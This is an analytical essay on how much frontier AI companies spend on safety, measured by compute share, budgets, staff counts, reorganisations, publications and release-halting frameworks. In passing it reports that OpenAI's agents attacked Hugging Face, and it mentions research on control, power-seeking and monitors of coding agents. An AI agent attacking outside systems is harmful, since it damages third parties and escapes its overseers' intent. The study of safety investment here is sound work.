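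A company's safety share can also change without anyone deciding to do more or less safety work. Suppose customer traffic doubles, and the company buys enough chips to serve the new customers and run classifiers on their requests. Safety research falls from 4% to about 3.3% of all compute, but safety research and classifiers together rise from 8% to about 9.8%. Someone could therefore accurately report either a fall or a rise in the safety share, depending on whether they count classifiers.

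Pacing would have an even larger effect. If the company cut capabilities R&D from 64% to 20% of its compute, used the freed chips to serve customers and left safety research at 4%, the safety share of R&D compute would rise from about 6% to about 17%, even though safety researchers had gained no chips. The company would arguably deserve the better number, since it would be building dangerous abilities more slowly relative to its work on controlling them, but the rise would not be evidence of more safety research.

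### What the companies spend

Money is easier to trace than compute, especially at a publicly traded company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and returned to an operating loss. Computing costs were a large part of the reason. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the company's filing, puts compute and infrastructure costs that quarter at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

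*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, compares the quarter with all of 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. The figures below are the nearest public equivalents for the three largest safety-minded developers, but they cover different things.

| Company | Period | Amount | What it covers |
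|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $433 million | Compute and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | Compute and infrastructure |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About $50 billion | Compute it has committed to buy |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 2024 | $49.3 billion | All research and development, including staff |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion in a year, not far below OpenAI's commitment for 2026. Alphabet's figure is older and much broader, covering work on everything from Android phones to self-driving cars. Alphabet does not report Google DeepMind's costs separately. It groups the cost of developing its general AI models with other central expenses, including philanthropy and part of its legal department.

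No frontier developer appears to report a safety budget. American accounting rules require a company to state what it spends on research and development, but not to separate safety research from capabilities research. An S-1, the registration statement a company files before going public, therefore gives better evidence of total spending but doesn't show how much goes to safety.

The safety spending that companies announce is mostly grants to others. In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. That year Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also joined several philanthropists in creating a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but did not specify how much would go to each. Grants reveal very little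 about a developer's own work, because $10 million is 0.2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

If Anthropic divided its compute as in Dean and Larsen's example, 4% of the $9.9 billion, or about $0.4 billion, would go to safety research in one quarter. Including the classifiers, the amount would be $0.8 billion. These figures only illustrate the scale and are not an estimate of Anthropic's budget, because the split is invented, the $9.9 billion includes infrastructure as well as chips, and salaries are left out.

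Anthropic's own 6% gives similar amounts. If between half and four-fifths of its compute spending was for R&D, and the July week was typical of the quarter, the safety part would be roughly $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion. Prices add some further uncertainty, because the $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term commitments, for which Anthropic paid considerably more than for the same compute under multi-year contracts. A project that ran on the more expensive chips would therefore account for a larger share of spending than of chip-hours.

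Even so, Anthropic's safety researchers may have $0.4 billion to spend on computing in one quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the whole company spent on it in 2023, when it was already training frontier models. That is good evidence that the safety work is more than a token effort. It is less reassuring about the risk, since on the same assumptions capabilities R&D received over $6 billion in the same quarter. Whether $0.4 billion is enough depends on how much harder models are to make safe as they become more capable.

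Anthropic has also promised to pay for a great deal of future capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments. The first sum alone is more than 22 times the company's annual compute spending at the third-quarter rate. The contracts don't dictate how Anthropic divides this capacity among different uses. If the company slowed its capabilities research, it would still have to pay, and it would presumably want to use the freed chips to serve customers. Dean and Larsen's example of pacing similarly assumes that the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A research slowdown need not leave chips idle, provided that enough people want to buy what the existing models can do.

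### The ratio of 10,000 to 1

Critics often say that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If frontier developers divided their own budgets that way, Anthropic would have spent about $1 million of its $9.9 billion on safety in the third quarter, which would pay for a handful of engineers and leave nothing for chips. Measured by staff, a single safety researcher at a company with 5,000 employees would be a larger share than that ratio implies.

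It is unclear who first calculated the 10,000 to 1 ratio, and people usually repeat it without the underlying figures. People who worry about existential risk have shared similar comparisons for years. In 2022 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around $50 million had gone to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on advancing it. If companies spent $5 billion, the ratio was 100 to 1. The boom in data centres provides the much larger capabilities figure needed to reach 10,000 to 1. The Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion over five years comes to about $1.4 trillion a year, which would give that ratio if safety spending were $140 million a year.

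A worldwide total of $140 million for safety can't include the developers' own work, since Anthropic's safety research alone probably used more than that in compute in a single quarter. That figure could only cover money that reaches charities, university groups and other outside researchers. The capabilities figure, by contrast, is too broad. Most of the trillions pay for buildings, power and chips, and many of those chips will be used to answer customers' questions or run other companies' software instead of training more capable models. The ratio therefore compares nearly all spending on AI with a small part of the spending on safety.

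Anthropic's own figure implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 within its R&D compute (94% to 6%), though the ratio would be lower if the company defined safety less narrowly. Other developers' ratios could be much higher or lower. If the inputs behind the 10,000 to 1 ratio are roughly right, it reflects a different problem, the small amount of money that goes to safety researchers who do not depend on a developer for their salaries and chips.

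## Staff

Safety research may need fewer chips than training a frontier model, but it needs skilled people at least as much. Staff numbers should therefore reflect some of the effort that a share of compute doesn't. No frontier developer seems to publish its number of safety staff, so the available figures come from outsiders. Two of the best-known counts for the same company differ by a factor of 13.

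### Two outside counts

The count that journalists repeat most comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives her figures as about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson calls her count a rough estimate, and according to Mentat she does not say which jobs she included. The total could include alignment researchers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, moderators and policy staff, or only some of these groups.

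The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson's total includes both numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 combined, fewer than OpenAI alone.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, estimates that the whole field had 604 full-time equivalents in technical research, at 67 active organisations, and about 500 in other safety work such as policy and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. Four of the developers are among the organisations listed.

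| Developer | Technical safety research | Other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | Not listed |

The four companies together have 90 of the 604 technical researchers, or about 15%. The British government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any one of the companies. If these counts are even roughly right, most technical safety researchers work outside the frontier developers, while the developers have most of the chips and all of the unreleased models.

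The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". Readers objected that the company figures were too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author replied that the count covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and conceded that it might undercount staff at companies that had grown quickly. It could also miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

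A third reader compared the post with the author's 2022 version and found that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers to over 100, apparently because the author kept finding people who had been in the field for years. The reader argued that if the 2025 count misses people at the same rate, it is too low by 50% to 100%, and the true number is between about 900 and 1,200. But part of the revision came from the new version's assumption that every organisation has always been its present size, which inflates the estimates for early years.

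The two counts rank the companies differently. OpenAI comes third in the LessWrong post, with 15 technical researchers, and first in Mentat's figures, with 200. The counts were made six months apart, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers unnoticed in that time. More likely, the larger figure includes many people who keep products safe for ordinary users, since a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of them. A count limited to research on existential risk would probably be closer to the smaller figure, though 15 looks too low for a company whose safety groups covered alignment, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities.

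Growth rates may be more reliable than totals, since the same omissions affect every year. The LessWrong post estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. A commenter thought the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If the rates were 21% and 35%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about two-fifths in five years.

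### OpenAI's share under different totals

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post hostile to the companies. OpenAI does not appear to publish how many of its employees do research. The table assumes that a quarter do, or 1,125 people.

| Safety staff | Share of all employees | Share of research staff |
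|---|---|---|
| 200, from Mentat | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| 15, from the LessWrong post | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The highest of the four shares is more than 50 times the lowest, and a journalist could defend using any of them. The 17.8% would fall to 13.3% if a third of the staff did research, and rise to 22.2% if a fifth did. The top right figure is also the least reliable, because it is meant to be a share of research staff and some of the 200 people counted are probably not researchers.

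For existential risk, safety researchers' share of research staff is a more useful measure than their share of all staff, because it compares the people trying to make models safe with the people making them more capable. Salespeople belong to neither group, though the revenue from sales pays for the next training run.

Safety staff's share of all employees also changes for reasons that have little to do with safety. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 people by the end of 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep the share constant, OpenAI would have to hire about 155 more safety staff.

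Anthropic is growing so fast that even its total number of employees is uncertain. Intelligibberish gives about 1,500, while *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson's column from the month before, gives roughly 2,000. The 40 technical researchers in the LessWrong post are 2.7% of the first total and 2% of the second.

### Where the companies are hiring

In early March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising more jobs in sales and related roles than in any other category. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an Epoch AI analysis of leading developers' openings, found that these roles had grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

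Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of the products.

They do not report a share for safety roles, but their figures imply a rough upper limit on safety research openings at OpenAI. The company was advertising 21 jobs in chip design, which they put at 3% of its openings, so it had about 700 openings. Research made up 7%, or about 50 jobs, compared with nearly 200 in sales. Any openings for safety researchers were presumably among those 50, along with jobs for people who train new models.

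Job postings are a weak guide to who already works at a company. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Research teams also find many of their people through fellowships and personal contacts, while sales teams that need hundreds of people in a dozen countries have to advertise. A hiring drive in sales reduces the shares of postings for safety and capabilities researchers by the same proportion, so a small share for safety is weak evidence about the balance between the two.

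### Reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has closed or dispersed at least three teams with safety-related names since 2024, and a fourth case is in dispute. Each time, critics took the closure as a sign that the company was giving up on the work, and the company replied that the work was continuing elsewhere.

OpenAI planned four years of work for its Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, but the team lasted only ten months. Both of its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI companies' safety troubles, recounts Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected safety for years and had given computing power and other resources to product teams. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. It put John Schulman in charge of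 alignment, but he left for Anthropic that August.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. It closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. The closure is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because Brundage said that OpenAI's leaders would not find his view controversial and that he was leaving largely for more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams.

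OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Intelligibberish counts seven people on the team and 苗 counts six, perhaps because only one of them included its leader, Joshua Achiam, who became the company's "chief futurist" and left in July after nine years there. OpenAI says the team was a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and that its closure was a routine reorganisation. Intelligibberish describes it as the group responsible for ensuring that OpenAI's work benefits humanity, and cites its closure and small size to show how few people work on safety. 苗 describes it as the successor to Superalignment, a research team with a four-year plan to align superintelligence. Both sources overstate the team's role, which was to explain the company's mission and not to do Superalignment's research.

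The July 2026 change was more important because it affected all of OpenAI's safety teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left after a restructuring. His group's work included model alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under someone who also led research.

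Chen's explanation, quoted by 苗, was that safety staff would be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. He also admitted that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. This pace matters when interpreting any headcount, because if a company tests twice as many models a year with the same testers, each model gets half as much of their time.

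There are reasonable arguments both for placing safety researchers in the teams that train models and for keeping them separate. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can change it while that is still easy, instead of objecting a week before release. But their manager is then also responsible for progress on the model, and when safety and progress conflict, no senior person has the sole job of taking the safety researchers' side.

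A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that this happened at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that the company called it streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. Its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

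The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Neither disputes that OpenAI has assigned different dangers to different senior people, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now understands all the dangers together. Jain may, since all the leaders report to her. But one executive is a poor substitute for a team if a model's abilities are dangerous only in combination, as with an agent that can both hack and improve itself.

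OpenAI's explanation may be true in all of these cases. If the company cared only about appearances, it would more likely have kept the old team names, since each closure brought bad publicity and a small team is cheap to keep. But the explanation is hard to test, because OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people were still doing the work a year after each closure. Repeated reorganisation also does harm even when nobody leaves, because a dispersed team loses its plan and the leader who argued for its chips. Superalignment is the strongest case for the critics, because OpenAI had announced a goal, a deadline and resources for it, and because Leike made his complaint under his own name.

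### Departures and the other companies' teams

苗 counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, and puts more blame on competition than on any manager. 苗 argues that as long as safety is a cost and products bring in the profit, safety teams at any competing company will lose disputes over chips and time.

Many of the people who left OpenAI still work on safety. Leike went to Anthropic, where he set up an Alignment Science team with much the same aim as his team at OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team, joined Anthropic's alignment researchers. Brundage and his former colleague Steven Adler went into non-profit work. Fortune (2024) noted that Anthropic had already gained the most from such moves when Leike joined. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic concentrate safety researchers at one developer without changing their number in the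 industry. That helps if Anthropic builds the most dangerous systems first, or if its rivals adopt what it learns. Otherwise, it leaves OpenAI with fewer people who know how to find faults in its models.

Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported his resignation as one of several public ones at OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Sharma's letter is evidence that even a company founded for safety faces commercial pressure, but he did not fault any particular decision by Anthropic, so it is hard to say what he thought the company should have done.

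A famous resignation does not necessarily reduce safety work. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew 159 million views on X, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). He worked on pretraining, so his departure very slightly raised the safety share of Anthropic's staff.

Google DeepMind has had no safety team closures as public as OpenAI's. In August 2024 the leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in 20 months. They did not give its size. The LessWrong estimate of 30 people, or the commenter's 40-plus, would make it small compared with the rest of the laboratory. The team has kept its purpose for longer than any of OpenAI's safety teams.

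Meta had an estimated five technical safety researchers in 2025, and xAI had an estimated two or three safety staff in early 2026. These numbers are so small that the definition of safety staff hardly matters, since either company could triple its team and still have fewer people than Anthropic has working on technical safety. Neither count includes a figure for Microsoft or the Chinese developers.

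### Why headcount is losing its meaning

These counts all leave out AI agents, which by August 2026 were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. So a safety team's share of the staff can be very different from its share of the work.

In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 researchers, 10 work on safety. For each day a researcher works, a capabilities researcher's agents do 3.1 days of work, while a safety researcher's agents do one. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, the safety team does 20 of every 389 days of work, or about 5%, although it has 10% of the people. If all the agents become ten times as productive, the safety team's share falls to 3.7%. As agents improve further, it approaches 3.5%, which is safety's share of the agents' work.

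One reason to expect such a gap is that an agent trying to speed up training can measure its own success by how fast the model learns, whereas a model's honesty is much harder to score, so a person has to interpret the results. Safety work would then keep needing people after capabilities work had stopped needing them, and safety's share of the staff could rise while its share of the research fell. The reverse could also happen with safety work that agents can score easily, such as searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

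Spending is already shifting from salaries to chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if half of that went on serving customers and the company had 10,000 employees, the rest came to about $500,000 per employee that quarter. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's business plan as relying on AI to build better AI, and such a plan depends much less on hiring more researchers.

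For now, people still matter a great deal because they choose the research questions and step in when agents go wrong. A safety researcher who directs many agents is harder to replace than one who runs experiments alone. When such a researcher leaves, a whole line of research may lose its direction, though the company's headcount falls by only one.

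## Published research

Safety researchers publish much of their work, so an outsider can use a company's papers and blog posts to estimate the share of its research that is about safety, without leaked budgets or guesses from LinkedIn. The outsider picks a list of sources, such as the company's research page or a database of papers, and classifies each item as safety or something else, by hand or with a language model. The share is the number of safety items divided by the total, and repeating the calculation for each year gives a trend.

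How much research a company appears to publish can depend heavily on which sources are counted. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese science-news report, describes a study of 317 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion each. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team looked for journal articles, conference papers and preprints led by a company's own staff. More than half of the companies had none. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more. But the team left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results. Counting these would make OpenAI look far more productive.

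### Safety's share of publications

The most direct attempt to measure the share of AI companies' research devoted to safety is a January 2026 blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The post rounds each safety probability to yes or no and fits a curve to each company's safety share over time.

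Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while the other two companies' shares rose slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The data don't fully support that claim. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year, so a few product announcements can change the trend. The count also missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and it gave a two-page post the same weight as a two-year project. The author concedes that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool Claude Code, publish more. Google DeepMind's index of papers also isn't really comparable with a company's front-page blog.

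The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, also counts their technical publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The count excludes capabilities research, papers on false statements and the reports that accompany new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
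|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of Anthropic's safety publications almost tripled, but their share of its posts fell. Google DeepMind's safety publications fell by about a third, while their share rose. The two counts use different lists, so they can't be combined exactly, but both patterns are consistent with Anthropic publishing more overall and Google DeepMind publishing less.

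xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral have no publications in the count. For xAI this agrees with the estimate of two or three safety staff. Z.ai, however, told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk and monitors how its own staff use its models, so a zero in print need not mean that nobody at the company works on the problem.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' research with that of universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "testing", then had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.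 The companies wrote 383 of them, about 15% of their 2,540 papers, and the universities wrote 795, about 12% of their 6,899.

Companies therefore devote a slightly larger share of their published research to safety than universities do, but this definition of safety is very broad and includes copyright, privacy and tests of ordinary performance. The share of the 383 papers about existential risk could be much smaller.

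Databases can also miss important work. Strauss and colleagues noticed that theirs apparently lacked OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, while they had counted 17,709 for all of OpenAI's generative AI research.

### Crowded and empty topics

Counting papers by topic can show what kind of safety research a company prefers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at the company, and sorts the 80 it found by the approach each fits best.

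| Approach | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Understand a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
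| Honesty | Get models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build small misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. A strict definition of safety would exclude much of the work on human feedback, which the companies have an obvious commercial reason to do.

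Interpretability research is harder to explain by profit because customers hardly notice it, though it may help a company recruit. Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. Of the topics in the table, interpretability is the best evidence that a company chose research for its bearing on long-term risk.

Delaney and colleagues also expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain little studied, given what companies stand to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and product quality. They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all mentoring outside researchers on model organisms and control. OpenAI had also described a system in which one model monitors its internal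 coding agents and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Model organisms and control were almost absent from the 2024 count, so that count is a poor guide to the companies' current priorities.

Strauss and colleagues focused more on harm to people already using AI. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only about 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and manipulative products. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical uses, while the universities had 53 on each. Neither group had any on addiction to chatbots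 or relationships with them.

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' shift towards alignment and testing research on commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the main danger. The second explanation is mildly encouraging for someone worried about existential risk, because it implies that the companies' safety research is more than customer protection. But the paper's "alignment" category includes making models useful, and its "testing" category includes measuring performance, so the shift is only weak evidence of concern about extinction.

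### What companies hold back

All these counts depend on what companies choose to publish, and the companies have said they treat safety research differently from capabilities research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its usual publishing, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Competition also favors publishing safety research, since a better training method is worth more if rivals don't have it, while a safety paper gives away less and attracts recruits.

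Carlini (2025) wrote *Career Update* as he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic. He had spent over twenty hours talking to people at every level of Anthropic. As he understood it, the company publishes its safety research because it thinks everyone needs to know how to make AI safe, but it regards training the best models as product development and keeps that work private.

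A company's publications overstate the safety share of its research if it publishes a larger fraction of its safety projects than of its other projects. Suppose a company finishes 200 research projects in a year, 20 of them about safety, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the other 180. Safety is then 10% of its research but half of its published research. In general, if s is the true safety share, p the fraction of safety projects published and q the fraction of other projects published, the published safety share is sp ÷ (sp + (1 − s)q). In this example p is 75% and q is about 8%, so a safety project is nine times as likely to be published.

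The trend can mislead as badly as the level. In each row below, the laboratory still finishes 200 projects.

| Invented case | Safety projects | Safety published | Other published | True share | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10% | 50% |
| It keeps more capabilities results secret | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10% | 75% |
| It does twice as much safety work, but its product teams publish far more | 40 | 30 | 60 | 20% | 33% |
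| Its reviewers block most safety papers too | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10% | 25% |

In the third case, outsiders would see the safety share fall by a third in a year when the actual share doubled. A similar effect may explain Anthropic's falling share, although the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

The 15% from Strauss and colleagues is weak evidence of how much of the companies' total research is on safety. By the same formula, the true share is about 6% if companies are three times as likely to publish a safety project as any other, and about 2% if they are nine times as likely. Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio, and it surely differs between them.

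Published research can also understate safety work, because companies withhold some safety results. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, since attackers can use a paper on a defence to learn how to get round it. Some safety methods also improve products, which gives companies a reason to keep them from competitors. And if a company publishes evidence of a fault in its own model, that evidence may be used against it in court.

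Google DeepMind has probably held back more safety research than its rivals' stated policies would suggest. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. The company said it remained committed to publishing. Carlini had resigned a month before the report, partly because getting security papers approved had become much harder. He wrote that he had been able to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. His colleagues may have been less persistent, in which case counts of published papers leave out their unpublished results.

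Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with chatbots, such as its work on predicting the shapes of proteins. These papers lower safety's share of its published research but don't take any effort away from safety in its Gemini models. That share may therefore understate Google DeepMind's emphasis on safety. It probably overstates Anthropic's, because Anthropic says it keeps most of its capabilities research private. A ranking of the two companies by published share mostly reflects their publication policies.

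Other safety work is public but does not appear in research papers. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a long report on its tests for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour. Strauss and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both excluded these reports. That avoids counting marketing as research, but a company that moved fifty people from writing papers to testing its next model would appear to have cut its safety research.

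Outside assessors can't fully correct for this secrecy while the companies control what the assessors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were concerned the findings could reveal trade secrets.

Missing topics are better evidence of neglect when a company has little reason to hide the work. Secrecy could easily explain the shortage of papers on robustness. It could also explain why companies publish almost no research on harm to users, since those findings could help people suing them. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for missing research on multi-agent safety, because a company would reveal few secrets by publishing general work on how AI systems cooperate or collude. The count of zero in 2024 was slightly unfair, since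 it missed Melting Pot, a set of tests that Google DeepMind built for cooperation between agents, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. But Strauss and colleagues, who used looser criteria and some of the same data, also found research on the safety of agents notably absent up to March 2025, little more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

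## What companies did when safety was costly

Holding back a finished model can cost a company many sales, while publishing a safety paper rarely costs any. Most large developers have a safety framework that describes when they would hold a model back. Typically, the company names a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have a particular safeguard in place, such as classifiers that block questions about weapons. Otherwise, it halts the release, and in some cases the training, until the safeguard is ready.

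The prospect of a halt strengthens the other steps because it means the product team needs the safeguard. Anthropic (2026) credited the original version of its framework with this effect when it explained the latest major rewrite. The company built classifiers to satisfy its own rule on chemical and biological weapons and switched them on in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, though the rule does not seem to have forced it to choose between safety and a launch.

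### Who can order a halt and who can waive it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that has one until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

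The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying a model in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. The first is when Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Neither situation covers a close race against careless rivals, the case that worries people most. In such a race, Anthropic promises mainly to publish its reasoning. If that reasoning relies heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

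Before releasing a model widely, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to accept a written case that the model is safe. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can stop a release that the company's executives want.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it halt a release? | Only with a clear lead or careful rivals | Yes, at High or Critical, until safeguards suffice | Yes, until an internal body accepts the safety case |
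| Must it halt training? | Only with a clear lead or careful rivals | Yes, at Critical, until safeguards suffice | No clear requirement |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An internal body of unclear independence |
| What loosens the rule? | A close race with careless rivals | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Rivals' failure to adopt similar protections |

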